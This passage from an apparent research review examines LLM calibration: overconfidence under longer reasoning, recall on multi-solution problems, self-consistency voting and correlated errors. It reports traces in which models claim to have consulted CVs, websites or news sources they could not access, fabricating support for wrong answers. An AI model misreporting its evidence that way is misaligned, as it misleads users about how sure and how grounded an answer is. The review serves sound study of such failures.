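In the experiments described so far, at most one of the competing answers is right. In other problems, the model must find every right answer, so it can be overconfident about how complete its list is. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, built a benchmark of 1,700 such problems. In some, the task is to find every course timetable that avoids clashes between teachers and rooms. In others, it is to find every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. For example, with the numbers 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45 and 48 and the target 62, there are five solutions, including 14 + 48 and 8 + 16 + 38.

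The researchers measured recall, the share of valid solutions that the model found, and used it in place of the share of right answers to calculate ECE. A model that lists two of the five subsets has a recall of 40%, so if it states 95% confidence, the gap is 55 percentage points.

The study compared models that write short traces (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off) with models that write long ones (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on). On the timetables, the short-trace models found few solutions but were very confident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.78 in every family. The long-trace models found more solutions and were less confident. As the number of valid solutions grew, the long-trace models became less confident, but the short-trace models stayed just as confident even though their recall dropped.

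More cautious models can still be poorly calibrated. The ECE of o4-mini was below 0.10, but both of the open long-trace models were above 0.56. In one set of results, Qwen3-8B with reasoning found only 10% of the valid timetables and had an ECE of 0.77. When told to recheck their lists, the models found few new solutions, averaging at most about 3% of all the valid ones, even for long-trace models.

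The wording of the confidence question may explain some of the models' apparent overconfidence. The prompt asked them to rate their confidence "in the proposed answer", without mentioning completeness, so a model that had found two correct subsets might reasonably be sure of both. However, the instructions did ask for every solution, so a low rating would still have been the better reply.

Only the Qwen3-8B comparison uses the same model in both conditions, so the other comparisons involve differences beyond trace length. Guan and colleagues therefore stopped long traces after different numbers of reflection steps. Recall rose and confidence fell as the number of steps increased. When they added "Wait, there may be other solutions" after a short-trace model's first answer, the model found more solutions, but its overconfidence fell only slightly.

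Exploration affects confidence unusually directly on this kind of problem, because each new solution proves that the earlier list was incomplete and gives the model a good reason to doubt the current one. When a question has only one answer, rejecting a rival should instead make the model more confident in the answers that remain. So the finding that long traces lower confidence on these problems doesn't show that they would, or should, lower it on others.

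### Questions on which people disagree

For some questions, the honest answer is a spread of probabilities. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a dataset in which 100 people judged each item. For most items, they decided whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. If 60 people choose one option, 30 another and 10 the third, a model that gives the first option 99% picks the majority answer but understates how much people disagree.

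The researchers compared seven reasoning models' scores for the answer options with human votes, before and after the reasoning trace. They didn't ask the models to state a confidence. After the trace, the spread of scores was closer to the spread of human votes for six of the seven models on each of the two three-option datasets, and for all seven on a two-option dataset. But on MNLI, one of the three-option datasets, five of the seven models became less accurate.

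To measure the effect of the trace's text, Chen and colleagues gave each of the seven models the traces from all seven, for 49 combinations. On MNLI, the choice of trace accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, but only 8.7% of the variation in how closely the spread of probabilities matched the human votes. The choice of model given the trace accounted for 83.3% of the variation in that match. The researchers conclude that a trace determines the top answer but has little effect on the probabilities of the others.

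The first half of that conclusion may be less impressive than it sounds. The first 70% of the trace accounted for only 18% of the variation in accuracy, and the figure rose to 99.5% once the models had also read the last tenth. Traces usually end by stating a conclusion, so the models may mostly have been copying it.

The second half goes further than the method allows. The calculation compares results from different traces, not results with and without a trace. If every trace brought a model equally close to the human votes, the choice of trace would account for none of the variation, even if the traces had produced all of the improvement. Something like this probably happened, since nearly all the combinations did move closer to the human votes.

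The scores also differ from the probabilities with which a model would choose each option, because Chen and colleagues divided each option's raw score by the total, which flattens the spread. Raw scores of 20, 18 and 16 become 37%, 33% and 30%, but a model that samples in the standard way would choose the options about 87%, 12% and 2% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence about how traces change a model's relative preferences than about whether a user would see honest uncertainty. A trace that ended with an estimate of how people would divide among the options, instead of a single verdict, might carry more of that uncertainty into the answer, but the experiment used only the models' ordinary traces.

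## Overconfidence after longer reasoning

A user who doubts a model's answer can often raise the effort setting and ask again. The longer trace may test the answer in a new way or only add more text in its favour. For example, a model might blame backups for a website that goes down every night. If it has the server's logs, it can use the extra tokens to check whether the site stayed up on a night without a backup. Without them, it can only write more about how backups use memory, which makes the answer look better supported even though the model has learnt nothing new.

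To test how longer reasoning affects overconfidence, researchers run one model on the same questions with different reasoning budgets. Overconfidence is the model's average stated confidence minus the share of its answers that are right, so it grows only when confidence rises more than accuracy. If accuracy rises more, the model becomes less overconfident even though its confidence has increased.

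### Confidence in wrong answers

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models typically stated more than 85% confidence, even when they were wrong. They appeared well calibrated on the two easiest of five question sets, where they got over 90% right. But they were severely overconfident on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, where they got less than 40% right.

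The researchers ran only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort, because these were the only models whose reasoning budget they could control well enough. According to the abstract, reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but the averages for these two models are more mixed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of everyday knowledge, little changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

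The models probably became more confident on GPQA too. If they were overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points while ECE fell by 5.5, so average confidence would have risen by about 5.3 points. On this reading, more reasoning raised confidence on both tests, but accuracy rose by at least as much only on GPQA.

Mei and colleagues also looked separately at questions the models got wrong at every effort setting. ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet between low and high effort.

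These figures can't show that calibration got worse. When every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero in every bin, so ECE equals the average confidence and any rise in confidence raises it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. At low effort it states 70% confidence every time and gets 70 right. At high effort it states 90% every time and gets 90 right, including all of the original 70. The model is perfectly calibrated at both settings, but its ECE on the ten questions it gets wrong both times rises from 0.70 to 0.90.

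The SimpleQA result is better evidence because it covers both right and wrong answers. Comparing accuracy at the same confidence level is also better evidence. With more reasoning effort, the models reported 85–100% confidence in more of their answers, but a smaller share of the answers they gave with 90–95% confidence were right.

### When a model reviews its own trace

Models can also use extra tokens to check a finished answer. Mei and colleagues had a model answer a question, then read the trace in a new session and give a new confidence without changing the answer. One prompt asked the model only to think about the trace. Another asked it to find flaws, and a third did the same but left out the original confidence.

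One question was when Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra (the correct answer is 1969). The trace used rough biographical dates to arrive at 1961, with 75% confidence. When prompted to find flaws, the model noted that the trace relied on guesses about the two men's lives, and lowered its confidence to 20%.

On average across the three harder question sets, the neutral prompt slightly raised expected calibration error (ECE), and the two critical prompts lowered it. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. On one chemistry question, Claude gave a wrong answer with 90% confidence, then raised its confidence to 95% on review with each of the three prompts, including the two that asked for flaws.

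If a model lowers its confidence after being asked to look for flaws, that doesn't show it found real flaws. Cutting every confidence score by 20 points will usually improve an overconfident model's ECE. On StrategyQA, where the models were right more often, the most critical prompt made ECE slightly worse, which suggests part of the effect is a general drop in confidence. AUROC would show whether confidence fell further for wrong answers than for right ones, but Mei and colleagues report only calibration errors.

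### Overestimating how sure experts are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* shows a much larger rise. Researchers at Stanford used reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists label many statements with their confidence, usually low, medium, high or very high. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess them. They then turned the labels into numbers from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts'.

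By this measure, the model was 6% overconfident with no reasoning and 21.3% overconfident with a budget of 384 tokens. In a second dataset, experts classify how strongly the evidence links substances and exposures to cancer. Overconfidence on that dataset rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

When the model guesses "high", it is estimating how confident the IPCC is, not how confident it is in its own guess. It might give that guess only a 40% chance of being right, but the researchers didn't measure this. Their result shows that a little reasoning led the model to overestimate experts' confidence in a claim. A model that does this may well be overconfident in its own answers too, but that has to be measured separately.

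Accuracy also didn't rise or fall steadily as the reasoning budget grew. It was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a budget between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure is uncertain by 5 or 6 percentage points in either direction, so the early gain could be due to chance.

Web search had a far bigger effect than reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% of the labels correctly without search and 89.3% with it. The researchers conclude that access to evidence matters more than the length of the reasoning. But the IPCC prints each label in brackets at the end of the statement, so a search could return both together. The experiment doesn't rule this out, so it only weakly supports the claim that search helps a model weigh evidence.

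### How a guess becomes a firm answer

Reasoning traces give some idea of how longer reasoning can inflate confidence. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked gpt-oss-20b when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence association. The prompt told the model to answer only if it was sure. At low reasoning effort, its reasoning included 2011, 2012 and 2014 as possible years, and it then replied "I don't know".

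At high effort, the trace starts out just as unsure but gradually settles on one year:

1. The model suggests that the award came "maybe in 2005".
2. It writes that it recalls reading an announcement from that year.
3. It imagines a line in Mylopoulos's CV that gives 2005, and agrees with it.
4. It writes that AAAI's website includes him in the list for 2005.
5. It concludes, "I'm fairly sure it's 2005".

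The right answer is 1993. The model couldn't open a CV or a website, so it invented this support. It also wrote that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which would rule out 1993.

By a count of rival answers, this is a plural trace. It mentions eight different years as possibilities, hedges throughout and repeatedly proposes to double-check. But the model had nothing to check the years against, so 2005 gained support mainly through repetition. (The low-effort trace had favoured 2012.)

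Zhao and colleagues looked for the same effect in 14 models, using three sets of factual questions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure, and recorded how many questions each model got right, got wrong or declined. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 got a prompt without this instruction, because with it they declined more than 80% of the questions.

Accuracy hardly improved with more reasoning for most models, but the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort, so it was attempting more questions without getting many more right.

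Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs went the other way. They gave fewer wrong answers after more reasoning, but mostly because they declined to answer more often. Extra reasoning therefore raised or lowered how often models answered much more than it changed how many questions they got right.

Willingness to answer is only an indirect measure of confidence. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask the models for probabilities, and a model could attempt more questions without being more confident if its training rewarded guessing. The evidence that models invent support for their answers also comes from a handful of traces rather than a count across many.

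The researchers measured where gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared in its SimpleQA traces. On average, this was 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% at high effort, which they describe as earlier. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so 17% of a typical long trace is about three times as many tokens as 46% of a short one. At high effort, the wrong answer probably first appeared after more tokens, but far more text followed it, and it recurred more often in that text.

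A very small budget can also make a model look cautious when it has run out of tokens. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still planning how to recall the amount of a bond from a 2006 court case when its reasoning stopped, and it declined to answer. With 512 tokens, it described checking CNN, *The New York Times* and summaries of court documents, though it had no search tool. All of these supposedly gave $2 million, but the right figure was $3,000. Interruptions like this may also have affected the climate results, since 384 tokens lies between these two budgets. But they can't fully explain those results, because accuracy on the climate statements peaked at even smaller budgets.

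### What reasoning can't supply

Zhao and colleagues also explain mathematically why accuracy stalls on such questions. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could work out from the question. The right answer is equally likely to be any of m candidates. Without outside sources, the trace comes entirely from the question and the trained model, so it can't contain more information about the right answer than the model already does.

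If I is the amount of that information in bits, a standard result called Fano's inequality sets a minimum on the chance of error, with "I don't know" counted as an error:

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) ÷ log₂(m)

Suppose there are 50 possible years and the model has no information about which is right. Then I is 0 and log₂(50) is about 5.64, so the chance of error is at least 82%, however long the trace is. The actual chance is 98%, because the model can only guess blindly among the 50 years.

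The inequality limits a model's accuracy but not its confidence. A model with no information about the answer could write ten thousand tokens and still correctly state 2% confidence. But experiments have found that models often become more willing to answer after longer reasoning, which the inequality doesn't predict. The argument also doesn't apply to math problems, where the question itself determines the answer and a model can work it out in a longer trace.

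Longer reasoning can improve accuracy when the model has access to an outside source. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions that depend on hard-to-find documents. When the model could search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

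Search helps less when no page contains the answer. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models for statistics such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious. The researchers had calculated the true values from raw data, so the exact figures didn't appear in published sources. In a small test at low effort, web search made the estimates worse overall. The typical error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It roughly halved for GPT-5.2, though that change could be due to chance. A model that finds a related but different statistic may rely on it too heavily, which would explain the contrast with the climate statements, where the source contained the answer.

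### A small study of trick questions

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a formal model of the process that the Mylopoulos trace seems to show. In the model, the first few tokens of a trace fix a hypothesis, and each later token is more likely to agree with it than to contradict it. Confidence depends on how consistent the text is, so it rises as the trace gets longer, while the chance of being right depends only on the first hypothesis and stays the same.

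Their experiment gives this idea little support. They put 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without special training for reasoning, and varied how much it reasoned by changing the wording of the prompt. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter model, but only without reasoning. Only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence figure. As the researchers acknowledge, a model may be more likely to leave out the figure when it is unsure, which would make the remaining answers look overconfident.

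| Amount of reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

Overconfidence fell by half from no reasoning to heavy reasoning. Average confidence rose from about 95% to 98%, but accuracy rose by 28 percentage points, which contradicts the model's assumption that reasoning leaves accuracy unchanged.

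The reported ECE values can't be right if they describe the same answers as the confidence and accuracy figures. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed ECE, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another in the overall gap but not in ECE. Here the gap is larger than ECE in every row, and about sixteen times as large in the last. The paper's claim that calibration is worst after light reasoning rests on these values, so it is worth keeping only as a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

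### Evidence from newer models

More recent measurements give little support to a general rule that longer reasoning increases overconfidence. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly at three effort levels. For each statistic, a model gave an estimate and a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level.

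This is extreme overconfidence, and effort did not significantly change it when the researchers combined the models. More effort did widen the ranges relative to the estimates, which is a sign of greater caution. The comparison is imperfect, because some models answered fewer and easier questions at low effort. DeepSeek's model used up its smallest budget so often that 89% of its responses were unusable.

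GPT-5 did slightly better with more reasoning in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, so the score did not improve beyond standard effort. GPT-5 may have got more questions right without becoming better at judging its own answers.

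*QuantSightBench* (2026) reports that more reasoning effort generally improved the calibration of the ranges models gave when forecasting numerical quantities, but that GPT-5.1 gained very little. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests models on questions about videos that don't contain the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same calibration score at its normal and low reasoning settings (0.199 and 0.197). Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at declining such questions, but had the opposite effect in another pair of models.

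Measurements of this kind seem to be lacking for the newest model families, GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. The strongest evidence that more reasoning effort inflates confidence comes from models released in 2025, and newer results vary too much to show whether the problem has shrunk or the tests have changed.

### Why reasoning models can still be better calibrated

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were usually better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts. This is compatible with larger reasoning budgets making calibration worse, because they compared different models, while the effort studies compare different budgets for the same model. For example, a reasoning model could have an ECE of 0.10 at its normal trace length and 0.13 at a higher setting, and still be better calibrated than a non-reasoning counterpart with an ECE of 0.18.

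Zhao and colleagues come close to showing both effects in the same models. Besides raising the effort, they compared six models with reasoning switched off and with a small amount of it. These are the results on SimpleQA, where the last column leaves out the questions that a model declined:

| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Share of attempted answers right, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
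| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

A little reasoning made GPT-5 much more accurate and much better at choosing which questions to attempt. Raising the effort further increased the rate of wrong answers by about 9 percentage points, almost back to the level without reasoning. The benefit doesn't require new knowledge. Reasoning didn't improve Qwen3-8B's accuracy, but the model stopped attempting many of the questions it would have got wrong.

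Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improves over the course of a trace, which is harder to reconcile with the effort studies. But when they cut a trace off halfway, its argument may be unfinished, whereas a model at low effort usually reaches a conclusion. Their result suggests that a model should finish its normal trace, but doesn't show that a longer one would be better.

The questions also differed. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model in Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment had most of the facts it needed, so comparing candidate answers could help it identify which facts it recalled unreliably. On SimpleQA, the facts were often missing. A model with partial information about Cleisthenes can recall something that counts against Pericles, but gpt-oss-20b had no information that counted against 2005.

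Training could matter as much as trace length. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how reasoning models work, describes a dispute over whether reasoning training increases hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. Some researchers find an increase only when developers use one of two methods, worked examples or reinforcement learning, without the other, while others find an increase even when developers combine them. Any such effect would influence a comparison between a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart, but not a comparison between reasoning budgets for the same model.

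Some rise in confidence during reasoning is legitimate. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning that it can solve the question from its confidence afterwards that a particular answer is right. A model that gives itself a 50% chance of solving an equation should be much surer once it has found a solution and checked it by substitution. But if it gives itself a 5% chance of knowing a date, its confidence should stay at about 5% after a long trace unless it has recalled something it can distinguish from a guess.

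## Sampling several traces and taking a vote

A model can produce several explanations without comparing them in any one trace. Suppose an engineer has a model analyse the nightly website crash 20 times. Eleven traces attribute the crash only to the backup, six only to the certificate renewal job and three only to a full disk. Together, these single-narrative traces contain three hypotheses, and the split gives some idea of how strongly the model favours each.

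Self-consistency uses this variation to choose an answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, describe a method that needs no extra training:

1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers.
2. Sample several traces for the same question, instead of taking one trace by greedy decoding.
3. Keep the final answer from each trace and discard the reasoning.
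4. Return the most common answer.

In the crash case, the backup wins the vote. Researchers usually call this method a majority vote, though the winning answer only needs more votes than any other.

The method has a simple justification. The probability that the model gives answer a is a sum over every trace r it could write:

P(a | question) = sum over r of P(r | question) × P(a | question, r)

There are too many possible traces to list, but sampling draws them in proportion to their probability. The share of sampled traces that end in a therefore estimates this sum, and the most common answer estimates the most probable one. Suppose the most probable trace has probability 10% and ends with the full disk, while 30 other traces have probability 2% each and end with the backup. A search for the most probable trace would return the full disk, although the backup has a total probability of 60%.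 The answer with the largest sum is the one the model is most likely to produce, which may not be the one most likely to be true.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its trace. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy was 59.9% with these weights and 74.4% without them. Probable traces are already sampled more often, so weighting counts their probability twice. It also gives short traces more influence, because every extra token makes a trace less probable. After the researchers adjusted for length, the weights were nearly equal and accuracy was 74.1%.

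In 2022, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% of the GSM8K problems right with a single greedy trace, and a vote of 40 traces added 18 percentage points. The much smaller UL2-20B only improved from 4.1% to 7.3%, since voting helps little when right answers are rare.

### When a vote helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each trace has a 60% chance of reaching the right one. A vote of five is right if three, four or five of the traces are:

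10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five independent traces each have a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote is then right 68% of the time. If each trace has only a 40% chance, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single trace. With 25 traces, the vote is right 85% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second.

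When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose each trace has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 10% chance of giving each of six wrong answers. A vote over five traces is then right about 60% of the time, if ties are broken at random, and a vote over many traces is almost always right. But if a single wrong answer has a 50% chance, a vote over many traces is almost always wrong.

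Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a test has two-option questions, and each trace has an 80% chance of being right on half of them and a 40% chance on the rest. A single trace averages 60%, and a majority vote of five traces averages 63%. With more traces, accuracy falls towards 50%, because the majority answer becomes right on nearly all of the first half and wrong on nearly all of the rest.

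In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found a similar split in two small non-reasoning models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting over 64 traces raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while the chance of a right answer fell on 65.7% of the questions. These counts make voting look worse than it was, since a drop from 5% to zero counts as much as a rise from 40% to 100%. Still, someone who asks one hard question usually can't tell whether voting will help or hurt on it.

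### Shared errors

The model writes each trace without seeing the others, so the traces for a single question are independent draws. But they share the same trained model and the same wording of the question, and either can make a wrong answer likely in every trace. In Jo's car-wash experiment, Qwen3-8B almost always recommended walking, so a vote would have chosen that wrong answer by a wide margin.

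*Odds Law* (2026) states this as a theorem about voters who share circumstances, such as the same training. With two possible answers and unlimited voters, the probability that the majority is wrong equals the probability that the shared circumstances give each voter a less than even chance of being right. More votes can cancel random mistakes but not errors caused by the shared circumstances.

A common formula converts n correlated votes into a smaller number of independent ones:

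effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the example of eight votes with a correlation of 0.3, which are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand votes are equivalent to only about ten. The formula describes how much the vote share varies by chance, but it doesn't show whether the winning answer is right.

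Measured correlations can be much higher. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) tested models that approved or rejected items, for example by deciding whether evidence supports a claim. Repeated samples from one model had a median error correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a vote among three samples hardly improved the decisions.

Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. The chance was higher with reasoning on for both models on all five tests. On MATH-500, it rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter one. When Althoubi kept only questions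 that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, the chance still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data. This fits the earlier finding that separate traces often pass through the same intermediate guesses.

Nitarach tried varying the instructions between attempts as a remedy, but it made little difference. gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level problems, using prompts that variously suggested starting from small cases, working backwards or classifying the problem first. Three mixtures of these strategies scored 40, 40 and 38, while the standard prompt averaged 39.3 over 21 runs. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse, but the standard prompt's scores ranged from 34 to 42, so the results only make a large benefit unlikely.

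Traces can also differ in their steps without differing in their answers. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3 models generate several solutions to each GSM8K problem, either independently or in sequence with the earlier solutions in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, 35% of the arithmetic steps in a set were distinct when the solutions were independent, compared with 80% when they were sequential. But the average number of distinct final answers was close to one either way (1.06 for independent solutions and 1.03 for sequential ones), so the sequential method produced more ways of reaching an answer without producing more hypotheses.

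Polling several models has the same weakness if they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. That comparison slightly favors the single model, because a user would have to know in advance which model is best.

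### What voting adds to reasoning models

Voting still helps reasoning models on hard questions. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of single traces with that of votes across 512 traces. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), voting raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 78.9% to 92.9%. For three models on difficult mathematics and science tests, the gain ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points.

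Easier tests leave less room for improvement. Loo (2025) found in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that sampling 15 traces raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost. The gain is only 1.6 percentage points, but it removes four-fifths of the errors. Loo had another model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so plain self-consistency might do slightly better or worse.

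Percentage points can mislead in Althoubi's comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models. On MATH-500, voting over eight traces added about 1 point for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, but the reasoning models started much closer to a perfect score. Both groups gained about a quarter of the points they were missing. Reasoning made wrong answers harder to outvote, but it roughly offset this by reducing the share of questions on which fewer than half of the traces were right, from 37% to 14% on average across the five tests.

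### Agreement as a measure of confidence

The share of traces that give the winning answer can also serve as a confidence score. For the backup, it is 11 out of 20, or 55%. If one trace guesses a date and states high confidence in it, but other traces end with different dates, the low agreement will reveal the guess.

A single trace may not show this disagreement. When Bahuguna looked at Qwen2.5-7B's samples that differed from the most common answer, the option letter the model wrote was typically hundreds of millions of times as probable as the best alternative. The model had already written its reasoning by that point, so this near-certainty probably reflects the conclusion it had just reached.

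Agreement between traces often distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones well. For the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on, Althoubi found that it had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.83 on four other tests. Counting hedges had an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.47 after Althoubi adjusted for length, so the number of hedges mostly reflected how much the model had written.

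The share of samples that agree on an answer can be a very poor estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 samples from GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement sets. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, and the shared answer was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement sets. Some of the agreement was due to the position of the options. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, even when Ding shuffled the options, so it would be safer to change their order from one sample to the next.

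Ding found high agreement on wrong answers in newer Claude models too. On 88% of 48 GPQA questions, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 36% of those cases. This error rate is probably not typical, because the model's overall accuracy in the test was only 58%. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports 84.8% on GPQA for the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though with a large sampling budget. Ding's questions or set-up may have been unusual.

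There is little direct evidence on whether agreement predicts correctness better than stated confidence does. Ding compared them on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31 and had an ECE of 0.30. Stated confidence, averaged over ten ratings, correlated at 0.21 and had an ECE of 0.32. These differences could easily be due to chance, especially as only 39 questions had usable ratings.

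Ding then ranked the questions in three ways: by agreement, by stated confidence and by the probability the model gave to its answer being true. Averaging the ranks lowered ECE to 0.13, but the correlation was no better than for agreement alone. Averaged ranks centre on 50%, which is close to the model's usual accuracy on GPQA, so the better calibration may come from the scale rather than from better information.

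### Weighting, filtering and stopping

Votes from more trustworthy traces could count for more. Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, scores a trace by how concentrated the model's probabilities were when it chose each token. A token scores highly when one candidate is nearly certain. Because an average over the whole trace can hide a short stretch of low scores, DeepConf averages over a limited window, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident stretch. It then drops the lowest-scoring traces and weights the remaining votes by their scores.

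These accuracies are for 512 traces per question, using the confidence of the last 2,048 tokens. BRUMO is another mathematics competition, and DeepSeek-8B is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model and test | Single trace | Plain vote | Keep top 90% | Keep top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
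| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 78.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |

Keeping only the top 10% of traces sometimes helped a great deal and sometimes did harm. The 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 is less impressive than it seems, because the test has 30 problems and the gain over a plain vote amounts to less than one of them. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, which reduces the random variation from sampling traces but not from the choice of problems.

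Weighting the votes without filtering out any traces barely changed accuracy. When Fu and colleagues weighted every trace by its average confidence, accuracy was within half a percentage point of a plain vote's. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test, and none was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose a different answer from the plain vote only 1.5% of the time, and it was right in 56% of those cases.

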